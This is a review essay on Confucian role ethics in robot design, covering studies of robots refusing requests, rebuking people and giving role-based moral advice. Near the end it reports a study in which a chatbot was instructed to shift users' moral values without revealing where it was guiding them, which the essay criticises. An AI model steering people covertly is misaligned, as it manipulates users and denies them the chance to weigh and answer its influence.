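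Because each role appeared in only one scene, the study cannot separate the effect of a role, such as teacher, from the effect of the request made in that scene. The requests also differed in how obviously wrong they were. Hiding important information is clearly questionable, which may be why the friend robot gained so little by explaining itself, while fetching a toolbox sounds harmless until one hears the reason against it. Participants also did not know anyone's role beforehand, whereas a real student would know who the teacher was. The study is good evidence that robots should give reasons, but it only weakly supports conclusions about which roles call for role-based reasons.

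### What a reason implies

Wen and colleagues suggest another explanation for the teacher robot's result. If Nao says it is refusing because it is Jesse's teacher, Jesse may infer that it would be acceptable for someone else to give the answer. But it could be wrong for anyone to help a student cheat. Wen and colleagues conclude that before a robot speaks, it should reason counterfactually about what its explanation implies for people in other roles and situations.

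The norm itself has the same flawed implication as the wording. If Nao were Jesse's friend, and this were its only norm about exams, the program would find nothing wrong with giving the answer. Counterfactual reasoning over that norm would therefore confirm Jesse's mistake. To correct it, a designer would have to add a norm that nobody may give answers to a person taking an exam, and that norm would not mention roles.

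The implication is sometimes harmless. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of refusals by language models, includes a category for replies that invoke the model's role or identity, such as "I am not a doctor". That reply suggests that a doctor could help, which is often true and useful to know. A role-based refusal misleads only when the action would also be wrong for people outside the role.

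Reasons about ability can mislead in a similar way. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, studied requests that a robot had both moral and practical reasons to refuse. If the robot says only that it is too weak to carry a stolen backpack, it suggests that a stronger robot would carry it. But people may overestimate the robot's strength if it says only that stealing is wrong.

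They showed 97 participants videos in which someone tells a robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup was empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. Each participant saw three such requests and chose the best of four replies to each, for 291 choices in all. People chose the moral reason alone 132 times, both reasons together 126 times, the practical reason alone 13 times and no reason 20 times. Neither the wrongness of the request nor its difficulty affected these preferences. Some participants felt that mentioning the robot's ability distracted from the moral point, while others wanted to know what the robot could do or thought that mentioning its ability would discourage further requests.

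The moral reasons in this study were about rudeness, distress and harm, and none mentioned a role. The result therefore supports giving moral reasons in general, which a rule-based robot can do just as well.

### Whether a role norm is still a rule

The exam norm looks very much like a rule, since it applies to every teacher and student and forbids a type of action under stated conditions. A programmer could list the teaching relationship among the contextual conditions, and the program would still forbid the same actions. Malle and his co-authors already count an agent's role as part of a norm's context. A Kantian could also accept the exam norm, since they could easily will that all teachers follow it.

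Rules can depend on relationships. "Stealing is wrong" depends on one, because taking a wallet is stealing only if the wallet belongs to someone else. So the 2022 system is a rule-based system whose rules mention roles. Wen and colleagues come close to saying this when they describe their approach as grounded in both deontological norms and Confucian roles.

Representing roles is still useful, even though it does not make role-based reasoning an alternative to reasoning with rules. Because the program stores relationships separately, a designer can write one norm for all teachers and update the graph when Jesse leaves the class. The program can also name the relationship when it explains a refusal. Filling in the graph also requires the designer to ask who each person is to the robot, which someone writing general prohibitions might never do.

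A more distinctively Confucian robot would have to be a particularist. Williams and colleagues say that early Confucians used imagination to work out what mattered in each situation, rather than appealing to predetermined principles. A feature that counts against an action in one case may not in another. In the 2022 study, the robot's norm was that a good friend does not hide important information from a friend. Suppose a man asks his household robot not to tell his fiancée about a slideshow he is preparing as a surprise for their wedding. The slideshow may be very important to her, but a good friend would keep the secret.

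A programmer could add an exception for pleasant surprises, then another for surprises that the fiancée would hate. Each exception improves the norm but makes it longer. The particularist argues that nobody can finish the list in advance. The programmer can answer that people can see which exception is missing from a written list, while a robot that relied on judgment alone would be harder to check.

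### A companion that learns

Zhu and colleagues tried to get the benefits of both in their example of Tina's companion robot, which starts with general obligations and revises them as it gets to know her. They don't specify what form the robot would store its lessons in. If it learns not to disturb Tina while she reads, it could add a norm about Tina. It would also have to decide whether the norm applies to others, such as Tina's guests or everyone who is reading. Wen showed in the 2023 dissertation how a system can automatically choose how specific to make a norm based on the strength of the evidence.

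Language models offer another way to combine preset and learned obligations, because they can read a household's rules and history in ordinary language. In *LUDIUS*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested current models as controllers for a household robot in simulated homes. In most of their tests, the robot had access to a memory of residents' preferences, house rules and its own promises from earlier in the week. The wedding slideshow comes from one of their scenarios, in which the robot fails if it reveals the secret, hints at it or lies.

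The models were very good at following stated norms. The researchers reversed the norms in 11 episodes about a family's Korean New Year customs, so that, for example, the robot should serve children before elders. In 56 of the 57 cases where a model had passed with the original norm, it also passed with the reversed one. Fang, Lian and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *RobotEQ* that giving models outside social knowledge consistently improved their judgments about proper robot behaviour.

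The models were worse at what Kim and colleagues call relationship modeling, deciding what to tell whom based on people's roles, their past together and how close and trusting they are. This was one of the three weakest of 15 skills. Those three had average pass rates between 63% and 68% across six models, while the best three averaged about 88%. This suggests that a robot can follow a role norm once someone has written it down, but has more trouble working out what a relationship requires. The simulation also makes Tina's case look easier than it is, because the robot's memory contained scripted correct responses to earlier events. A real companion would have to learn from a history that included its own mistakes.

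These results make much of the 2020 complaint about language models out of date, since a model that changes its conduct when the norm changes is doing more than repeating familiar text. Part of the complaint still holds, because even when a language model refuses correctly and gives a good reason, its behaviour alone does not show that it acted on that reason. In the 2022 program, by contrast, anyone can look up which norm produced a refusal.

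### Whether a robot can hold a role

All of this assumes that a robot can be a teacher or a friend, which the philosopher Seumas Miller doubts. In *Robots, institutional roles and joint action* (2025), he distinguishes organisational roles from institutional ones. An organisational role consists of tasks that fit together with other people's tasks, such as moving and storing furniture in a warehouse, and a robot could fill a simple one. An institutional role, such as teacher, doctor or police officer, also carries moral rights and duties. Miller argues that existing robots cannot hold such a role because they cannot recognise moral considerations or act for their sake. They also do not care about anyone, so a robot cannot literally be a friend, or a carer in the sense of someone who cares.

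If Miller is right, a robot can be a teammate in the warehouse, but Nao's statement to Jesse, "I am your teacher," is strictly false. Confucians have reason to agree, because they hold that a nurse who only follows rules is not yet a caring nurse, and a program that looks up role norms only follows rules.

Zhu and Williams can reply that people will expect certain conduct from a robot tutor whether or not it is truly a teacher. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, where they write of roles that an AI system "serves to emulate or occupy". They imagine a lonely and depressed user who confides in a chatbot, which declines to discuss personal matters and recommends looking for help elsewhere. This would look like a serious fault in a mental health screener but might be a sensible limit for a maths tutor. Whether the response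 is appropriate depends on the chatbot's role, even if the chatbot has no feelings about the user.

This reply justifies designing robots around roles, because designers need to know what people will reasonably expect, but it doesn't justify every claim a robot makes about itself. "My job is to help you learn" describes Nao's function, and Miller could accept it. "I am your friend" suggests that the robot cares, which would mislead a lonely user far more than "I am your teacher" would mislead Jesse.

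Earp and colleagues also point out that relationships with AI systems are "layered", because the company that provides the system shapes how the system and the user interact. Tina's companion may have obligations to her as a friend, while its maker decides what it remembers and whom it tells. The 2022 graph could represent this if a designer added the company as another party and drew a line between it and the robot. Otherwise, the program would reason about Tina's friendship with the robot without considering the company's role.

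## Whether robots should rebuke people, and whether role-based language works

Suppose someone tells a robot to destroy "the computer" in a room that contains two. A robot designed to clear up ambiguity will ask which one. Blake Jackson and Tom Williams had people imagine this exchange or watch it on video, and questioned them before and after. According to Zhu and colleagues' summary, people became more confident that the robot thought destroying the computer was permissible and that it would do so. They also came to see it as more permissible themselves. By asking which computer, the robot had implied that the request was acceptable, though it had said nothing in favour of destroying computers.

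In 2020, Zhu and colleagues developed the 2018 workshop talk on moral rebukes into a journal article that starts from this finding. They call the evidence preliminary, and it covers what people said about an act rather than how they behaved. Still, it is a good reason for a robot to check whether a request is wrong before asking how to carry it out.

The finding does not show that the robot should blame anyone, since a neutral refusal, such as "I can't do that", would also avoid condoning the request. A moral rebuke goes further by blaming the person for what they proposed. Other experiments that Zhu and colleagues cite support some kind of objection, but not always a harsh one. In one, a robot's refusals and displays of distress persuaded people to abandon a questionable task. In another, a robot made a joke in response to rudeness within a team, and the team became more aware of the rudeness.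 Jackson, Wen and Williams also found that people liked a robot more when the severity of its response matched that of the wrong.

### The friend who objects

The Confucian case for blame starts with friendship. In the *Analects*, good friends care about each other's moral development, so a friend who sees you about to do wrong should remonstrate with you, even if doing so is impolite. Someone who only pleases her friends deprives them of chances to become better. Zhu and colleagues extend this duty to robot teammates and companions, and cite Liu's principle that robots should help people who are trying to improve morally.

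Zhu and Williams expect a rebuke to work in two ways. It can remind people not to treat others as they would not want to be treated, which is the Confucian version of the Golden Rule. The person who wants the computer destroyed would not want to lose their own. A rebuke can also stir what Mencius called the "heart of shame", an inborn tendency that can grow into the virtue of righteousness. Shame affects the body as well as the mind, so the person may blush or sweat. With repeated experience, people should learn to question their own conduct without waiting for the robot to do it. This self-questioning distinguishes an exemplary person from a petty one, who looks for faults in others.

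The last step, from shame to self-reflection, is the most doubtful. Someone who feels ashamed in front of a robot may examine their own conduct, or may stop making such requests only when the robot is there. Zhu and colleagues treat the effect on self-reflection as a hypothesis and call for experiments.

### When a robot should hold back

Zhu and colleagues want robots to be selective about when they rebuke people. They think blame works best before the act, and cite Confucius's advice not to censure what is already past. They also say a friend should blame someone only if this is likely to make the person reflect. To judge that, a robot would need some model of what the person thinks and feels.

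Research on persuasion suggests that this condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Zhu and colleagues cite a study in which blunt language worked better on people who already agreed that an issue was important, while polite language worked better on people who did not. A rebuke may therefore work best on people who already suspect that their request is wrong. People who see nothing wrong with their request need correction more, but may respond better to a gentler approach.

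Strangers raise a different problem, because a robot has no friendship with them. Zhu and colleagues answer with the Confucian idea of "care with distinction", that people owe the most to those closest to them. A robot would then have less responsibility for a stranger's moral growth, but it would have as much reason to refuse a stranger's request as a friend's, since the owner would lose the computer whoever asked.

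They also accept that a son's rebuke of his father may be ineffective or inappropriate because of the difference in power. They give this little weight for robots, which rarely play the part of a son. But robots are often subordinates. In two of the five human-robot relationships that Williams and colleagues proposed, a person owns or supervises the robot. The difficulty also arises in the case with which the argument began, because anyone who orders a robot to destroy a computer is treating it as a subordinate.

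The relationship between child and parent is a better Confucian model for this case than friendship. The *Analects* advises children to remonstrate with their parents gently and to remain respectful if the parents do not listen. A subordinate robot could likewise point out that the computer belongs to someone else and decline to help. The robot would still have a duty to object, but most of the argument for having it blame people would be lost. A robot that is a long-term companion or teammate has a better claim to speak as a friend, if a robot can be a friend at all, which Miller denies.

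### Shame and teaching without judgment

The philosopher Alexis Elder examines the link between blame and moral growth in *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships* (2023). Elder notes that European and North American researchers often regard shame as destructive because it makes people defensive. Confucian philosophers do not recommend every kind of shame either. According to the *Analects*, people should not be ashamed of poor clothes or of asking questions of those below them, but they should be ashamed of failing to live up to their words. On this account, a rebuke helps only if it makes people ashamed of the right things.

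Elder's main challenge comes from educational technology. Students often took teachers' comments on their drafts as personal attacks and revised very little. When they believed the comments came from software, they rewrote much more and resented the criticism less. In language teaching, students with a robot tutor made more mistakes early on but improved more in the long run, perhaps because they were less afraid of embarrassment. In both cases, the technology seems to have helped because students did not feel judged, an advantage a robot would lose if it tried to make people ashamed.

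One could reply that moral learning depends on other people's judgment in a way that learning a language does not. Elder considers this reply ad hoc unless someone can explain the difference. One could also blame poor relationships between students and their teachers. Elder takes this more seriously, but points out that the students learned from machines they had no particular affection for.

Elder proposes a solution by comparing robots to cartoons. People see a smiley face simply as a smile, but they read meaning into every flaw of an almost realistic human face. Similarly, a robot's criticism may lack the personal history and suspected motives that make a teacher's criticism hurt. Elder adds that, for Confucians, mature shame means measuring oneself against an imagined exemplary person rather than against everyone's actual opinions. A simplified figure like a robot might help people practise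 this. Elder therefore defends robot rebukes, with qualifications.

This defence fits badly with the original argument. Zhu and colleagues expect the heart of shame to develop in long, affectionate relationships with robots that people regard as agents, but Elder's robots help partly because they are less like people. The classroom examples are also better evidence for robots that correct people calmly than for robots that rebuke them, since telling a student that a paragraph is unclear does not accuse the student of anything.

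### Counting articles for a robot

In the experiments on role-based language, a robot gave people moral advice or a reminder before they had done anything wrong, which is milder than a rebuke. The researchers compared different ways of wording it. Zhu and colleagues had predicted in 2020 that role-based language would prompt more reflection, because listeners who hear "a good teacher would not do that" have to work out the norm that "cheating is wrong" states directly.

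Wen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies*, ran four online experiments with 316 American crowdworkers, people who do small tasks on the internet for pay. A Nao robot on video asked them to count every "a", "an" and "the" in a passage from an 1847 book about trades. It then gave one of three messages before they did the same with a second passage:

- The norm-based message said that they were "obligated to provide high quality data" if they accepted payment.
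- The role-based message said that "a good paid research participant helps researchers by providing high quality data".
- The control message only thanked them and told them to continue.

The researchers expected both moral messages to help, and the norm-based one to help more in such a short session. They also used a questionnaire about people's attitudes and intentions towards doing paid work well. Answering it might change how carefully people worked, so the researchers gave it at different times in each experiment.

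| Experiment | Participants | When they answered the questionnaire | Bayes factor for an effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | Before the first passage, and between the message and the second passage | 0.49 |
| 2 | 48 | Before the first passage, and after the second | 0.30 |
| 3 | 108 | After the second passage | 0.11 |
| 4 | 105 | Between the message and the second passage | 15.1 |

Bayes factors above 3 count as evidence that the message made a difference, and those below about 0.33 as evidence that it did not. Only the fourth experiment showed an effect on accuracy. In that experiment, people who heard the role-based message improved more than those who heard the control message (Bayes factor 17.6) or the norm-based message (7.8). In the second experiment, the role-based message improved people's attitudes towards careful work, but the overall Bayes factor for an effect was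 3.1, only just above the threshold.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire in the fourth experiment let people reflect on their role before they returned to work. This fits the Confucian view that moral growth requires both reflection and practice. But people in the first experiment also answered the questionnaire at that point, without a clear improvement. The researchers suggest that these people had less room for change because they had already seen the questionnaire before the first passage. That is possible, but the first experiment was also only about half the size of the fourth, which made an improvement harder to detect.

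The results also call for caution because the researchers found evidence of an effect in two of 16 tests across the four experiments. They acknowledge that some positive findings may be false. The questionnaire also repeatedly mentioned doing a job for pay, which echoed the role-based message, so it may have reminded people of the robot's words without making them think more deeply about their role.

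The choice of role also raises an ethical problem, because an employer who defines the "good worker" can use role-based language to get more work from employees without helping them become better people. Wen and colleagues chose to encourage careful work because many crowdworkers value it, but they warn that companies could use persuasive robots to encourage overwork.

### A direct test of reflection

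Wen, Kim and colleagues tested the explanation directly in a follow-up experiment, reported in *On Further Reflection... Moral Reflections Enhance Robotic Moral Persuasive Capability*. They recruited 119 people for the same counting task and gave each either the norm-based or the role-based message. Half then wrote about what the robot had said and how convincing they found it, with a minimum of three minutes for each question.

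Participants who did the reflection exercise made about 3.6 fewer errors on the second passage than on the first, while the others made about 0.2 fewer. The Bayes factor for an effect of reflection was 34.8. For message type it was 0.19, so the data were about five times more likely if message type made no difference. The factor for an interaction was 0.26, which is moderate evidence that the benefit of reflection did not depend on message type. The researchers had predicted a larger benefit with the role-based message.

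This is stronger evidence than the earlier result because the researchers designed the study to test reflection and used an exercise that favoured neither message. It counts against any special advantage for role-based language in this task. However, it does not show that the robot's moral message was necessary. Everyone heard one, so six minutes of writing about the robot's request might have made people more careful even without any moral language in it.

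People's written responses give little support to the 2020 prediction. They used more words about roles after the role-based message, but they may have been repeating what they had just heard. People who heard the norm-based message wrote more, averaging 375 characters compared with 309.

### Advice against cheating

Counting carefully takes effort, but people gain little by counting carelessly. Boyoung Kim, who co-wrote both counting studies, led a series of experiments in which people could earn money by lying. In *Robots as Moral Advisors*, Kim, Wen and colleagues (2021) asked 199 American crowdworkers to roll a virtual die in private and report the result. Reporting a five earned the largest bonus, 90 cents, and reporting a six earned nothing. Participants also learned that a larger bonus for them would leave less for the next person.

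Before the roll, a Nao robot on video gave one of three kinds of advice or none. Its rule-based advice was that cheating is morally wrong, its identity-based advice was that cheating would make the participant a cheater, and its role-based advice was that a good member of the crowdworking community would not cheat. If everyone had been honest, about 17% would have reported a five. Without advice, 35% reported a five, compared with 38% after the rule-based advice, 43% after the role-based advice and 48% after the identity-based advice. None of these three rates differed significantly from the rate without advice.

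In a second study, with 663 online participants, Kim, Wen and colleagues (2021) recorded the actual rolls, so they could tell who had lied. They also compared the robot with a human adviser on video. When the human gave the role-based advice, the odds of cheating were 62% lower than without advice. The robot's advice had no significant effect, whichever ethical theory it drew on.

This suggests that role-based wording can work and that people may discount it when it comes from a robot. But the evidence is thin. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the human's advice ran from 0.14 to 0.95, so the true effect could be large or almost nothing. The reported results compare advice with no advice separately for each speaker, so they do not establish that the human was more persuasive than the robot.

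In three later studies of honesty, Kim, Wen and colleagues (2024) found that a robot's advice did not deter cheating, whether it was based on rules, identity or roles. Introducing the robot as morally capable did not help either. People who saw it as more morally capable were more likely to cheat, which the researchers interpret as reactance, the tendency to resist pressure on one's freedom of choice.

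The link with reactance is a correlation, so it does not show that people cheated because they saw the robot as morally capable. It is still awkward for the rebuke argument, which requires people to recognise the robot as an agent. If that recognition also makes people resist a mild warning, they may resist a rebuke even more.

### Donations in person

Role-based advice did better in a laboratory study from 2023. In *The impact of different ethical frameworks underlying a robot's advice on charitable donations*, Kim, Wen and colleagues gave students at George Mason University nine tickets each in a lottery for a $50 gift card. A Pepper robot in the room told them about a fund for fellow students with financial or health problems. It then said either that helping people in need is a moral principle that applies to everyone, or that students have responsibilities to one another as friends and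 members of the university. Afterwards it lowered its head and went into rest mode so the students could decide in private how many tickets to give.

The researchers used data from 61 students. Those who heard the role-based advice donated a median of seven tickets, compared with four for those who heard the rule-based advice. The researchers did not report an effect size, but their figures imply a fairly small one, a rank-biserial correlation of about 0.25. This means that a random student from the role-based group would have donated more than a random student from the rule-based group about 62% of the time, counting ties as half.

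The result was barely statistically significant, with a p-value of .048 on a test that looked only for a difference in the predicted direction. A test for a difference in either direction would have given about .10. The study also had no group without advice, so the role-based advice may have increased donations or the rule-based advice may have reduced them. Among students who heard the rule-based advice, those who felt closest to other students gave the least, and Kim and colleagues wonder whether this advice put some people off.

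Only the role-based advice described the people in need as possible friends, and this wording may have mattered more than the reminder of the donor's own role. Kim and colleagues warn that such advice could encourage people to favour their own group over outsiders.

### Why the results differ

The donation study may have succeeded where the honesty studies failed because it was the only one of these experiments that clearly put people in a room with a robot. But the tasks also differed, since the students were deciding whether to be generous towards people they might know, while the crowdworkers could take extra money at a stranger's expense. Being a student at a particular university may also mean more than being a "good community member" on a website for paid tasks. Researchers could separate the effect of the robot's presence from these other differences by having it give the same advice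 about the same choice both in person and on video.

Chance is at least as plausible an explanation. The donation result is weak, and the first counting result depended on one of four experiments. When the researchers tested that result with a better reflection exercise, the advantage of role-based language disappeared. The donation paper cites the first counting study in support of Confucian advice but does not mention the follow-up. The experiments give little reason to expect role-based language to work better in general, though it could still have a modest advantage when people share a real community with those they can help.

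Culture might also matter, but the evidence is very limited. All the participants whose location was reported lived in the United States. In the first honesty study, Kim and colleagues measured how much participants valued their group over their own independence. They expected the role-based advice to work better on people who valued their group more, but found no such relationship. They have since called for comparisons with East Asian countries, where Confucian ideas have had more influence.

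The central Confucian claim is about how people change over years, but none of these experiments followed people beyond a single session. Accuracy on a second passage can show that someone took more care for a few minutes, but not that they became more conscientious. The experiments also did not measure shame, so the mechanism behind the rebuke argument remains untested.

The role-language experiments do not appear to have been directly replicated in 2025 or 2026, but related work suggests that machines can influence conduct and values. In *Robots to the Rescue* (2025), Gummerum, Hanoch and colleagues found that a robot's discouragement made young adults take fewer risks, although the study was not about moral language. According to *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), short conversations with a chatbot can have lasting effects on people's moral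 values.

However, the chatbot's instructions were almost the opposite of a Confucian friend's duty. It was to stay calm, avoid accusations, express understanding before offering another view, and not reveal where it was guiding the user. A friend who remonstrates objects openly, so the other person can consider the objection and answer it. People who do not know that a chatbot is steering them cannot do this, and a lasting change in their values would not by itself count as self-cultivation.
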